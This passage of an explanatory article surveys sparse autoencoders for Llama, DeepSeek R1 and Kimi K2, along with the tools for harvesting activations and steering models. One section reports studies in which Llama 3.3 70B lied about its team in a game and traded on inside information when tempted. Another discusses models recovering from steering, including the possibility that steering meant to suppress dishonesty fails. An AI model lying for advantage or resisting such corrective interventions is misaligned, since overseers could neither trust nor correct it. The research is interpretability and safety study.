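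The remaining 90 per cent of features include some that scored 2, which the scale describes as a broad theme "lacking structure", so not all of them have a clear meaning. In their own check, He and colleagues did not try to distinguish between scores of 2 to 5. The test also covers only the strongest activations. An average feature of a small dictionary is active about 76,000 times in 50 million tokens, and its 20 strongest passages may look much more consistent than the rest.

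Goodfire used a more demanding test for its own SAE. It collected passages across the full range of activation strengths and checked whether a language model could use a feature's label to tell a passage where the feature was active from one where it wasn't. In a harder version, the wrong passages came from the ten features with the most similar labels. A vague label fails this test, even though its feature can still get a high rating for how coherent 20 passages look.

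He and colleagues also checked how often features are active. They aimed for about 10 per cent of features to be inactive throughout 100,000 tokens, and for fewer than 2 per cent to be active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These very active features are usually hard to interpret, and Goodfire avoided TopK and JumpReLU in 2024 because it was concerned that both produce some of them. But the 2 per cent limit cannot detect the problem in these dictionaries. If 50 features are active on an average token, at most 500 can be active on a tenth of all tokens. That is only 1.5 per cent of 32,768, so a dictionary could pass even if every feature active on any token were of this kind.

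### Brexit and feature splitting

A broad feature in a small dictionary often gives way to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. He et al. examined one case in the residual stream at layer 15. They started from a feature in the small dictionary that is active on text about harmful historical events and collected the features whose directions were closest to it, 36 in all, from the small dictionary, the large one and a plain SAE. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

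All 36 features concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters and similar events. The least similar pair had a similarity of 0.28, while the highest value among tens of thousands of random directions was about 0.1. The large dictionary had a feature active only on text about Brexit. Its closest match in the smaller dictionaries was a general feature for historical movements.

He et al. conclude that a larger dictionary can learn entirely new features, and that the Brexit feature is not merely a linear combination of features in the small dictionary. Taken literally, the second claim is almost certainly wrong. The small dictionary has 32,768 directions in a space of only 4,096 dimensions, so some combination of them can produce practically any direction. The important question is whether a few of them are enough, for instance "historical movements" plus "Britain" plus "European Union", but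 He et al. did not test this. A single example also cannot show how common such cases are among the 98,304 additional features in the large dictionary.

If a researcher searches the small dictionary for Brexit and finds nothing, Llama may still have the concept. The number of concepts at a layer also depends on the size of the dictionary.

Zhengfu He and colleagues found that TopK and plain SAEs of the same size mostly learned similar directions, far more similar than chance would produce. They did not compare two runs of the same design from different random starting points, which would show how much the learned directions depend on the starting point.

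### Longer texts and the instruct model

The training documents had at most 1,024 tokens, so He and colleagues also tested the autoencoders on longer texts. They ran 166 documents of 8,192 tokens through Llama and measured the reconstruction at layer 15. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. This number could rise because the autoencoders used a threshold, whereas TopK would have kept it at 50. The error had levelled off by the end of the documents. Some of the increase may come from the different material, since these documents came from a long-text benchmark rather than SlimPajama.

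Many researchers care more about the instruct version of Llama, which people talk to, than about the base model. Zhengfu He and colleagues inserted the dictionaries they had trained on the base model into the instruct model, then ran it on WildChat, a public set of real ChatGPT conversations. At every layer except the last, the added loss and the number of active features were about the same as on the base model or better. With the large dictionary at layer 15, the added loss was 0.090 on the instruct model and 0.162 on the base model.

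Both the model and the text changed between the two measurements, so the lower figure does not show that the dictionary fits the instruct model better. Errors in an activation may degrade Llama's predictions less on chat text, which is how He and colleagues explain the lower figure. Measuring the fit requires a comparison with a dictionary trained on the instruct model.

*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) had made that comparison on Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. In the middle layer, a dictionary from the base model preserved the chat model's predictions nearly as well as one trained on the chat model. The Mistral results show why the Llama figures are hard to interpret, because the added loss went down even though the fit got worse. As in Llama, the base dictionary added less to the chat model's loss (0.10) than to the base model's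 (0.12). But the chat model's own dictionary added only 0.08 and explained 69 per cent of the variance, compared with 61 per cent for the base dictionary.

Kissane and colleagues found that the transfer failed on Google's first Gemma 2B model and on activations of unusual length, such as those at the marker that opens a text. These activations made up less than 1 per cent of the total, but the errors spread to other tokens, and the researchers had to filter the unusual activations out of much of their analysis.

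*Llama Scope* does not investigate the exception at the last layer, whose output Llama converts almost directly into scores for the next token. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same pattern in Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. A dictionary trained on the base version worked in the instruct version at five depths but failed at the deepest layer. The researchers trained dictionaries on both versions, so their result is better evidence for transfer than the Llama figures.

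### Goodfire's chat dictionaries

The successful transfer is compatible with Goodfire's preference for chat data. Added loss is an average over all tokens, and few of those tokens are the conversation markers that matter so much to Goodfire. A dictionary trained on the base model can therefore have low added loss and still lack the features for those markers.

Goodfire's September 2024 SAE covered only the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. It was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real conversations with various chatbots. Goodfire used the plain ReLU design with a penalty on activation strengths, partly because it was concerned about features that are active too often and partly to save time.

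Goodfire also tried mixing chats with web text. The mixture produced a wider range of features, but many more of them were rarely or never active, and even the interpretable ones worked less well for steering. Goodfire guesses that a feature becomes interpretable earlier in training than it becomes useful for steering, and that each feature gets less training in a mixed data set of the same size. If that is right, it also affects Llama Scope, which was trained on very varied text. He et al. tested how interpretable the features are and how well they reconstruct the model's activations, but not whether steering with them works.

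McGrath adds that L0 was not a good guide to quality in these experiments. Below about 100 active features per token, SAEs with a lower L0 were not noticeably more interpretable. L0 also counts every activation equally, including those too weak to matter. Llama Scope's L0 of 50 is therefore not evidence that its features are better than those of SAEs with a higher L0.

In January 2025 Goodfire published an SAE for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, again at layer 19, with an L0 of 91. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes a steering test, which He and colleagues did not attempt. Goodfire steered the model towards behaviours such as talking like a pirate or sounding melancholy, gave it greetings, creative tasks and factual questions, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade each response from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance. The announcement does not include the scores.

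According to the model card for Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, the company removed "toxic features" before the release, and safety researchers can ask for them. The public dictionary therefore has gaps for anyone studying how Llama handles harmful requests. For feature labels, the card refers users to Goodfire's API, which has since been retired.

| | Llama Scope | Goodfire, 2024 | Goodfire, 2025 |
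|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Training text | SlimPajama | LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Coverage | 32 layers, four places each | Layer 19, residual stream | Layer 19 |
| Average L0 | 50 | Not given | 91 |
| Access | Download | Web page, now retired | Download, without "toxic" features |

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained a third public set for Llama 3.1 8B, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, on about 8.5 billion tokens of web text.

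### Later uses

Two years after its release, researchers still use Llama Scope, sometimes for purposes that have little to do with explaining the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used the large layer-15 dictionary to find matching entries in different databases, such as two table columns that hold the same kind of data. The method compares which features are active on each entry and gives rare features more weight. It beat a comparison of the raw activations on 13 of 14 measures, but beat an adjusted version of them on only 10. Because Llama Scope covers every layer, the knowledge-graph and cross-lingual experiments could be repeated at other depths. The features beat the raw activations in 16 of 18 combinations of task and layer.

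The Fudan team has extended the suite to other models. Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* lists dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Llama Scope 2 followed in April 2026. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* lists it for a small Alibaba model, despite the Llama name.

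## What do the sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 contain and show?

Goodfire offered access to an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024 and published the SAE's weights in January 2025. In April 2025 it released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire describes these as the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model and for any model of that scale.

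### One layer of Llama 3.3 70B

Llama 3.3 70B is an instruct model with 80 layers and 8,192-dimensional activations. Goodfire's model card, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, describes an SAE for layer 50 with an L0 of 121. Goodfire trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same dataset it had used for its 8B SAEs.

The card does not give the number of features, but the size of the file does. Goodfire stores the SAE as 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, and the file is 4.3 GB. An SAE with F features has two matrices of F × 8,192 entries and two short vectors, so

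4 × (2 × 8,192 × F + F + 8,192) ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹

This gives F ≈ 65,600, but the file size is rounded, so the true number could be anywhere from about 64,800 to 66,400. Eight times the activation length is 65,536, which falls in that range, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives exactly that figure. Neuronpedia's numbering is also consistent with it, since the site has a page for feature 65,279.

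Goodfire's dictionary for the 70B model has 65,536 features, half as many as the larger dictionaries that He and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B. The 70B model's activations are also twice as long, so the expansion factor is 8 compared with 32. A larger model probably represents more concepts, so this dictionary is likely to merge or miss more of them. The dictionary is small partly because Goodfire designed it for steering. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that narrow, sparse dictionaries steer better in the company's experience, though the company expects wider ones to be better for classifying text.

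Goodfire also tested how faithfully the SAE reconstructs activations, but its announcement gives only the L0. No published figure for this SAE can be compared with the added loss that He and colleagues measured for Llama Scope.

The features cover a wide range for a dictionary trained only on chats. Goodfire found clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, cognitive biases, and the sounds and spellings of words. Some features make fine distinctions between types of behaviour, but Goodfire had not checked whether steering with them has different effects. Neuronpedia generates its feature labels with a small Gemini model, and their quality varies a lot. Feature 65,279 is labelled "running large models", and it does raise the scores of the tokens " model" and " models". Feature 45,033 is labelled "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which doesn't name a concept.

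Before the release, Goodfire removed about 3.5 per cent of the features, or roughly 2,300, compared with about 30 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures include dead features, which are never active, so not all the removed features were harmful. Most of the harmful ones related to graphic descriptions of crimes in the chat data.

The removed features probably account for some of the missing labels. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and the removal explains at most 2,300 of the about 4,000 without one. The download is still large enough for all 65,536, which suggests that Goodfire blanked the removed features instead of deleting them from the file.

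### Pirate speech about the Andromeda Galaxy

To demonstrate steering, Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude graded each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate expressions appeared. At around 0.5, the style changed completely and the grade Claude gave jumped. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, apart from the size of the galaxy. At 1, many were wrong, and the model converted astronomical quantities into knots and other nautical units, with much smaller values. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but Claude's grade stayed high.

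The grade stayed high because Goodfire had not asked Claude to check facts. Goodfire points out that a separate accuracy score would fix this problem, but a grader would still miss other kinds of damage it wasn't asked to check for. The steering tests for the January release have the same gap, because Claude graded only coherence and relevance. Goodfire does not know how steering damages the model's recall of facts. The demonstration covers one feature and one question, so it does not show how common the damage is.

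### Reading other models' text

Jiang and colleagues used the 70B SAE to analyse text from other sources, such as the answers of rival chatbots. They ran each document through Llama and recorded each feature's highest activation across the document's tokens. This turns a document into a list of 65,536 numbers, each with a readable label.

Researchers compared two collections of text by counting how many documents in each activated a given feature and looking for the largest differences. They applied this to answers from xAI's Grok-4 and nine other leading models to the same 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often. A language model checked such findings by reading the answers, so they don't depend on the feature labels alone. The usual alternative, having a language model read the texts and propose differences, cost 2 to 8 times as much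 and found smaller differences on average.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for accidental patterns in the data that Ai2 used to train Tulu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with a "hope" feature in the answers, because many example solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, especially on problems that had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes on programming questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never used it.

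The dictionary also did well at finding documents by style or behaviour, although Goodfire had expected narrow dictionaries to be weaker at classification tasks like this. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a conventional search method returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. The SAE's advantage was clearest on chat answers and reasoning traces, which resemble its training data. Jiang and colleagues had to write new labels for some features because the original ones were unreliable.

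These results show that the features are useful for sorting text, but not that Llama itself uses them when it writes.

### Do "deception" features control deception?

Two studies intervened on features with labels related to deception, and they reached very different conclusions.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to focus continuously on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. In each trial they turned two to four features related to deception or role-play up or down. The model said it was conscious in 96 per cent of 50 trials when the features were turned down, and in 16 per cent when they were turned up. Under three other starting conditions, such as a prompt to write about Roman history, it never claimed to be conscious, whether the features were turned up or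 down.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, turning up role-play features should produce more of them. Since the opposite happened, they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious, though they do not claim that it is conscious. They also ran the same intervention on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, so they suspect that the features represent honesty in general.

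This comparison is between two steered models, so it does not show whether turning the features down made Llama more truthful than usual. At least part of the gap may come from steering itself, because in Goodfire's pirate test, turning up a feature unrelated to honesty also made the model less factually accurate, at strengths not far above those Berg and colleagues used. Turning up unrelated features by the same amount and rerunning TruthfulQA could separate the two explanations.

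DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether such features control lying when a lie is useful. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a transcript of an invented party game in which it secretly led one team, the Slugs, and the other players asked which team it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. The model claimed to be a Snail, and it kept lying when the researchers turned features with deception labels all the way down or up. Across the whole study, they tried more than 100 such features, including "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", which Berg and colleagues had also used. By contrast, turning down a feature labelled as being about bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

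DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that lying may depend on computations that no single feature captures. The labels could be wrong in a specific way, because each one summarises the texts on which a feature is active. A feature that is active on stories about con artists will get a label about deception, but it may represent deception as a topic, just as the banana feature represents bananas. Turning it down would then change what the model writes about but not whether it lies.

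Both results can be correct, because denying consciousness, repeating a misconception and lying to win a game are different behaviours. But the second result is evidence against the idea that these features control honesty in general. It is weaker evidence than the first in one respect, because DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and report the steering tests without success rates.

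They had more success with a method that doesn't use the labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information and compared its features on prompts where it made the trade with its features on prompts where it refused. The two groups formed separate clusters in a plot. In a parallel analysis of the 8B model, the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, trading and data formats. The clusters may therefore reflect the wording of the prompts more than the model's decision, and the researchers did not report a test on new prompts.

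### Two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* contains two SAEs for layer 37 of R1's 61 layers. Goodfire trained the general reasoning SAE on R1's activations for its own published set of reasoning problems. The mathematics SAE uses OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset of mathematical reasoning. Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for one of them, listed as the "logic SAE" on the model card, and replaced it on 17 April 2025.

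An SAE is useful only to someone who can get activations from the model, and R1's weights take up about 670 GB even at one byte per parameter. Goodfire therefore also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Anyone can search these on an ordinary computer to see what a feature responds to, but can't use them to test the feature on new text or steer with it. The databases also leave out weaker activations.

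Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports features for behaviours typical of reasoning models, including backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning to try another). It also describes two unexpected results from steering R1 that Goodfire had not seen in other models and had not yet studied systematically.

### Steering after "Okay, so the user..."

Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a model's response, but this had no useful effect on R1. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". In one example, the researchers asked R1 for 1024 times 2 and turned up a division feature to make it divide instead. This worked at strengths 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

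Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 treats the opening phrase as part of the prompt because the phrase was so common in the reasoning it was trained on. More than 95 per cent of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". R1's activations give the hypothesis some support. Language models usually have a few tokens with unusually strong activations, which Goodfire calls attention sinks, at the very start of the response. In R1 they appeared near the end of the opening phrase, as if the response started there. Goodfire also saw that the active features changed markedly between the prompt with the opening phrase, the chain of thought and the final answer.

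This evidence is correlational. A researcher could test the hypothesis by forcing R1 to begin with an unusual sentence and checking whether steering then works from the first token. Whatever the cause, anyone who steers R1 from the start and sees no effect may wrongly conclude that the feature does nothing.

### Too much steering

In most models, steering with a feature more strongly increases its effect until the output becomes incoherent. For example, a model steered with a feature for dogs talks more and more about dogs until it stops making sense. With some features, R1 returned to its original behaviour as the steering got stronger, and its output became incoherent only at still higher strengths.

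Goodfire gives the example of a feature it labelled "Answer Quickly", which shortens R1's chain of thought. For the question "What is the meaning of life?", it worked at strengths 5 to 7, but at higher strengths the chain of thought returned to its original length.

Goodfire's working hypothesis is that when steering disturbs R1's activations too much, the model implicitly detects that it is confused and corrects course. Goodfire thinks training on reasoning may encourage this, since reasoning models often detect that an approach isn't working and start again. If so, steering to suppress dishonest answers could fail in the same way.

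The closest later test, in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), used Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model. The researchers asked the model to explain everyday and academic topics while steering it towards something unrelated. The work isn't fully independent of Goodfire, because Murat Cubuktepe co-wrote both this paper and Goodfire's posts on the two models.

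In one run, Llama was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability reasonably well, although the steering was still on. A language model counted such explicit restarts and scored the text before and after each one.

| Condition (Llama 3.3 70B) | Responses with a restart | Responses with a restart that improved the answer |
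|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with 26 selected features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Four smaller Llama and Gemma models restarted successfully in less than 1 per cent of responses. McKenzie and colleagues had found the 26 features by comparing answers that matched their question with answers to other questions. Switching off random features of similar strength did not reduce the rate of successful restarts, so the effect is specific to this set. But about half of the 26 were more active on the matching answers, whereas a detector of irrelevant text should be less active on them. The researchers therefore do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

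The directions came from the SAE for layer 50, but the team added them at layer 33 because this gave clearer results. A direction learned at one layer may not mean the same thing at another. Steering with directions made from Wikipedia articles, without any SAE, gave almost the same rate of successful restarts (3.6 per cent), so the main result does not depend on using layer 50 SAE directions at layer 33.

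Off-topic text is enough to make Llama restart its response, even without steering. McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered Llama continue the off-topic beginnings of steered responses. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

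Relevant text in the context only partly explains how the steered model stays on topic after correcting itself. Across 447 cases, continuations written under steering scored an average of 8.7 without any help and 30.4 after a relevant passage as long as the model's own correction. The model's own text after the correction scored 54.5. The remaining difference could come from an internal mechanism, or the model's own correction may be a better context than a generic relevant passage.

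This weakens the case that only reasoning training produces recovery from steering, and it offers an explanation for R1's recovery that doesn't require an internal sense of confusion. That explanation fits "Answer Quickly" less well, because a short chain of thought contains nothing irrelevant for the model to notice. The two models also respond differently to steering strength. Llama recovered most often at moderate strengths, and stronger steering led to repetitive text without a return to normal in between, though the count would have missed any recovery without an explicit restart. Settling the question for R1 would require running the same controls on it, and apparently nobody has published such a test.

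### Other models of this size

Now that Goodfire's API is gone, researchers who want to use the 70B SAE have to run Llama themselves or use a third party. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* added the model with Goodfire's SAE, so users can enter their own text and see which features are active. They can also browse the features on the site's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page.

Goodfire has also worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion of the model's activations overnight and steering the model partway through its chain of thought. But in September 2026, the models Goodfire offered for download on Hugging Face did not include an SAE for Kimi K2. They did include an SAE for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that came out of a hackathon.

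Neuronpedia also hosts SAEs for gpt-oss-20b by the researcher Andy Arditi, and an SAE for the 32B version of Ai2's Olmo 3. There appears to be no public SAE for gpt-oss-120b.

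## How are activations collected from models of hundreds of billions of parameters?

To train an SAE on a model like DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, researchers first run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations, a step they call harvesting. One GPU is enough to do this for Llama 3.1 8B, but a model with a trillion parameters needs several, and the fast programs that run such models normally return only text. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) explains how the company solved this problem for Kimi K2 Thinking. For the R1 SAEs, Goodfire had run the model with its own software.

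### The size of the job

Goodfire harvested activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer. Kimi K2's activations are 7,168 numbers long, so at 2 bytes per number the raw data comes to

3 × 10⁹ tokens × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 43 TB

On disk it took up about 33 TB after compression. Saving all 61 layers in the same way would take about 2,000 TB.

Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, while a trillion-parameter model needs billions because it encodes more concepts and finer distinctions. Goodfire's run used 3 billion tokens, a modest amount for a model of that size, given that EleutherAI used 8.5 billion for its SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire calls the run an initial pass.

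Goodfire collected activations at 14,000 tokens per second on one eight-GPU node. At that speed, 3 billion tokens take about 60 hours on one node or 6 hours on ten. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of an unoptimised speed, they would take 347 days. Goodfire also estimates that a simpler approach on ten nodes would have taken closer to a week, which works out at about 500 tokens per second per node. Its engineering therefore probably made collection about 30 times faster, rather than the 140 times that the 100-token example suggests.

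Ten nodes running for six hours use 480 GPU-hours. Even at an assumed 10 dollars per GPU-hour, that costs less than 5,000 dollars, excluding SAE training, text preparation and engineers' time. For most research groups, the harder part is probably finding people who can modify the software and getting enough eight-GPU machines.

### Reading a finished text

A model processes text in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, it reads the prompt. All the tokens are known in advance, so the GPUs can process many of them in parallel. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes through the model. In each pass, the GPUs fetch weights and stored results from memory to compute a single new token per conversation, so they spend much of their time moving data.

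The activation at a token depends only on that token and the earlier ones. If a researcher feeds a finished answer back into the model as a prompt, the activations are the same as when the model wrote it, apart from small rounding differences. Goodfire therefore prepared the model's responses beforehand and collected activations as the model processed them. The rate of 14,000 tokens per second applies only to this step.

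### Why fast servers get in the way

An inference server is a program that runs a model for many users at once and keeps the GPUs as busy as possible. Goodfire modified a copy of SGLang, one of the two leading open-source servers. The techniques that make these servers fast also make it hard to tell which token an activation belongs to.

Goodfire's software has to match each row of activations to its token using SGLang's internal records, some of which mean different things in prefill and decode. For example, suppose the server processes 1,000 tokens per pass and receives three texts of 300, 50 and 1,200 tokens. It joins them into one list and blocks attention between them so that they don't influence each other. The first pass covers the first two texts and 650 tokens of the third, and the second pass covers the remaining 550. Row 351 of the first block of activations then belongs to the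 third text's first token, and row 1 of the second block belongs to its 651st.

An SAE could learn from the activations without this information, but researchers could not then find the passages they need to label its features.

Splitting the weights across the eight GPUs causes another difficulty, because each GPU computes only part of each result before they combine the parts. If the software copies an activation before then, it gets an incomplete vector, and if it copies the finished vector from every GPU, it gets eight identical ones. Goodfire captured the residual stream after the MLP's output had been added, when the GPUs had already combined their results, so it didn't have to assemble the vectors itself.

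### Copying without stopping the model

At 14,000 tokens per second, a node produces about 200 MB of activations per second at one layer. Ordinary hardware can move that much data. The danger is that the GPUs stop and wait each time the software copies a batch to main memory or to disk. Goodfire avoided the wait by splitting the work into steps that run at their own pace:

- The GPU copies the activations into a reserved part of its own memory, which is fast, and continues with the next pass.
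- The software puts a small record in a queue, with the location of the copy, the texts it came from and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
- A separate thread waits for the signal and moves the activations to main memory.
- Another thread splits the batch back into individual texts, labels each piece with its position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

Goodfire also chose not to use CUDA graphs, a common optimisation that pre-records sequences of GPU operations. CUDA graphs make it harder to insert the code that captures activations, and they mainly speed up decoding, which Goodfire did not need.

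Because Goodfire stored the 33 TB of activations from Kimi K2, it can train another SAE on them without running the model again. Llama Scope instead generated activations during SAE training and discarded them.

### What the Kimi K2 SAE can do

Goodfire trained an SAE on the harvested activations and steered Kimi K2 Thinking with its features, which it could turn up or down while the model was writing its chain of thought. An episode of the podcast Latent Space includes a live demonstration of real-time steering in a trillion-parameter model. A reasoning model's chain of thought also depends on the prompt, but steering can change the reasoning after it has started. Goodfire considers this important because it believes prompting generally changes a model's output but not its reasoning, which is too strong a claim.

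Goodfire presents selected examples, which show that steering works with some features but not how many. It does not report the SAE's layer, number of features, L0 or reconstruction quality, or any steering scores. It also does not say whether Kimi K2 resists steering in the first few tokens of its response, as R1 did. It released neither the SAE nor the modified server. Its account would help a skilled team build a similar system, but outsiders cannot check what the features represent.

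### Running experiments on someone else's copy

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25 per cent. The paper suggests that this is partly because larger models are difficult to run. Small models also allow faster experiments and have better tools, and the survey cannot show how much each reason contributes.

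The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project led by Northeastern University, keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs so that researchers do not have to run the models themselves. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source Python library. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in the MLP at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to a value of 10, which made the model invert the meaning of its output from "truth" to "lie".

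NNsight records such instructions as a graph of operations instead of running them immediately. If the researcher chooses remote execution, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF. The server inserts the operations into the model's normal computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. NDIF splits the weights of Llama 3.1 405B across many GPUs, and each GPU receives the whole graph and applies it to its own slice.

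Sending the experiment to the model avoids downloading large amounts of data. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each producing 16,384 numbers per token, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 4 GB of residual-stream activations. Downloading them would take more than a minute over the connection of about 60 MB per second that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used in one of their tests. That test compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which participants' computers each run some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at running a model normally, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed an activation, because Petals had to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back.

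In a comparison with running the model on a cluster node, NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Remote execution adds a roughly constant communication delay, but it saves the time needed to load the weights, which grows with the size of the model.

NDIF lets several people share one copy of a model by applying each experiment's changes only to that experiment. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers insert arbitrary code, so each of them needs a separate copy for safety.

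NDIF is free. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, educational and research users need a US affiliation or a collaborator with one to use its computers, which run on the Delta system at the University of Illinois and are funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers without either can still use NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20b among the available models, and users can request others, including checkpoints. NDIF's *Get Started* also mentions "DeepSeek-R1 models", which may mean the smaller distilled models and not R1 itself.

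A shared service is better suited to short experiments than to collecting activations on Goodfire's scale. Even at Goodfire's speed, processing 3 billion tokens would occupy an eight-GPU node for two and a half days.

### Neuronpedia's hosted models

Neuronpedia requires even less from its users, because it runs both the models and their SAEs. Users can test their own texts on the website or through an API, steer some of the models, and search more than 50 million features and other directions by their labels.

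Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* (November 2025) gives a limit of four prompts per batch request, each with at most 256 tokens, for Llama 3.3 70B, the site's largest model at the time. At 1,024 tokens per request, collecting activations for 3 billion tokens would take about 2.9 million requests. A researcher can still test a few hundred prompts within this limit, but 256 tokens is too short for most chains of thought.

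These limits may have changed. In January 2026 Neuronpedia said that many of its new servers used NNsight and a related library. In August it introduced its own software. Neuronpedia's founder, Johnny Lin, writes in *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026) that the software's higher speed allows the site to raise its usage limits, accept longer texts and host larger models, but he does not give the new limits.

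### Tools for researchers with their own GPUs

vLLM, the other leading inference server, has been able to save activations without modification since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the developers added this for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. Some of these small models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass them along. The new feature adds a dummy small model that does no computation and simply stores the activations in vLLM's cache. Because vLLM already keeps track of which token each cache entry belongs to, this also solves the labelling problem that Goodfire had to handle in its own code.

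The first version saves activations only for the prompt, runs on a single machine, which can have several GPUs, and makes the server wait while it writes to disk. Activations from four layers of an 8B Qwen model take up 268 MB for one text of 8,000 tokens.

*vLLM-Lens*, a free plug-in in a UK government code repository, is designed for models that need several machines. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 dialogues using nodes with four Nvidia H100 GPUs:

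| Model | Parameters | Nodes | Time for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 1 min 58 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 1 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM 5 | 745 billion | 5 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4 min 26 s |

A university group that can borrow 16 such GPUs for an afternoon could therefore test a probe on a trillion-parameter model many times. In a separate comparison on a 30-billion-parameter model, *vLLM-Lens* was 8 times as fast as the standard Transformers library and about 11 times as fast as the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM. Its developers tuned the plug-in on the cluster they used for the comparison, and they report that a newer version of NNsight is as fast on one GPU, though 1.9 times slower on four. The plug-in can read and change only the residual stream unless the user adds code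 for other parts of the model.

Other tools capture activations from more parts of the model. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) can also read attention patterns, for instance to detect prompt injection (instructions an attacker has hidden in a model's input). *DMI* captures attention patterns and MLP outputs, and it works with the CUDA graphs that Goodfire avoided. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, DMI captures activations during decode as well as prefill, so researchers can follow a chain of thought as the model writes it.

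Neuronpedia's interp-engine, which anyone can download, gives access to 34 places in a model and uses the same names for them in every architecture. Lin reports that it has more than 40 times the throughput of the Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. He also describes a calculator that suggests which GPUs a researcher needs for a given model and experiment.

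## What changes when the developer trains the dictionaries, as with Qwen-Scope?

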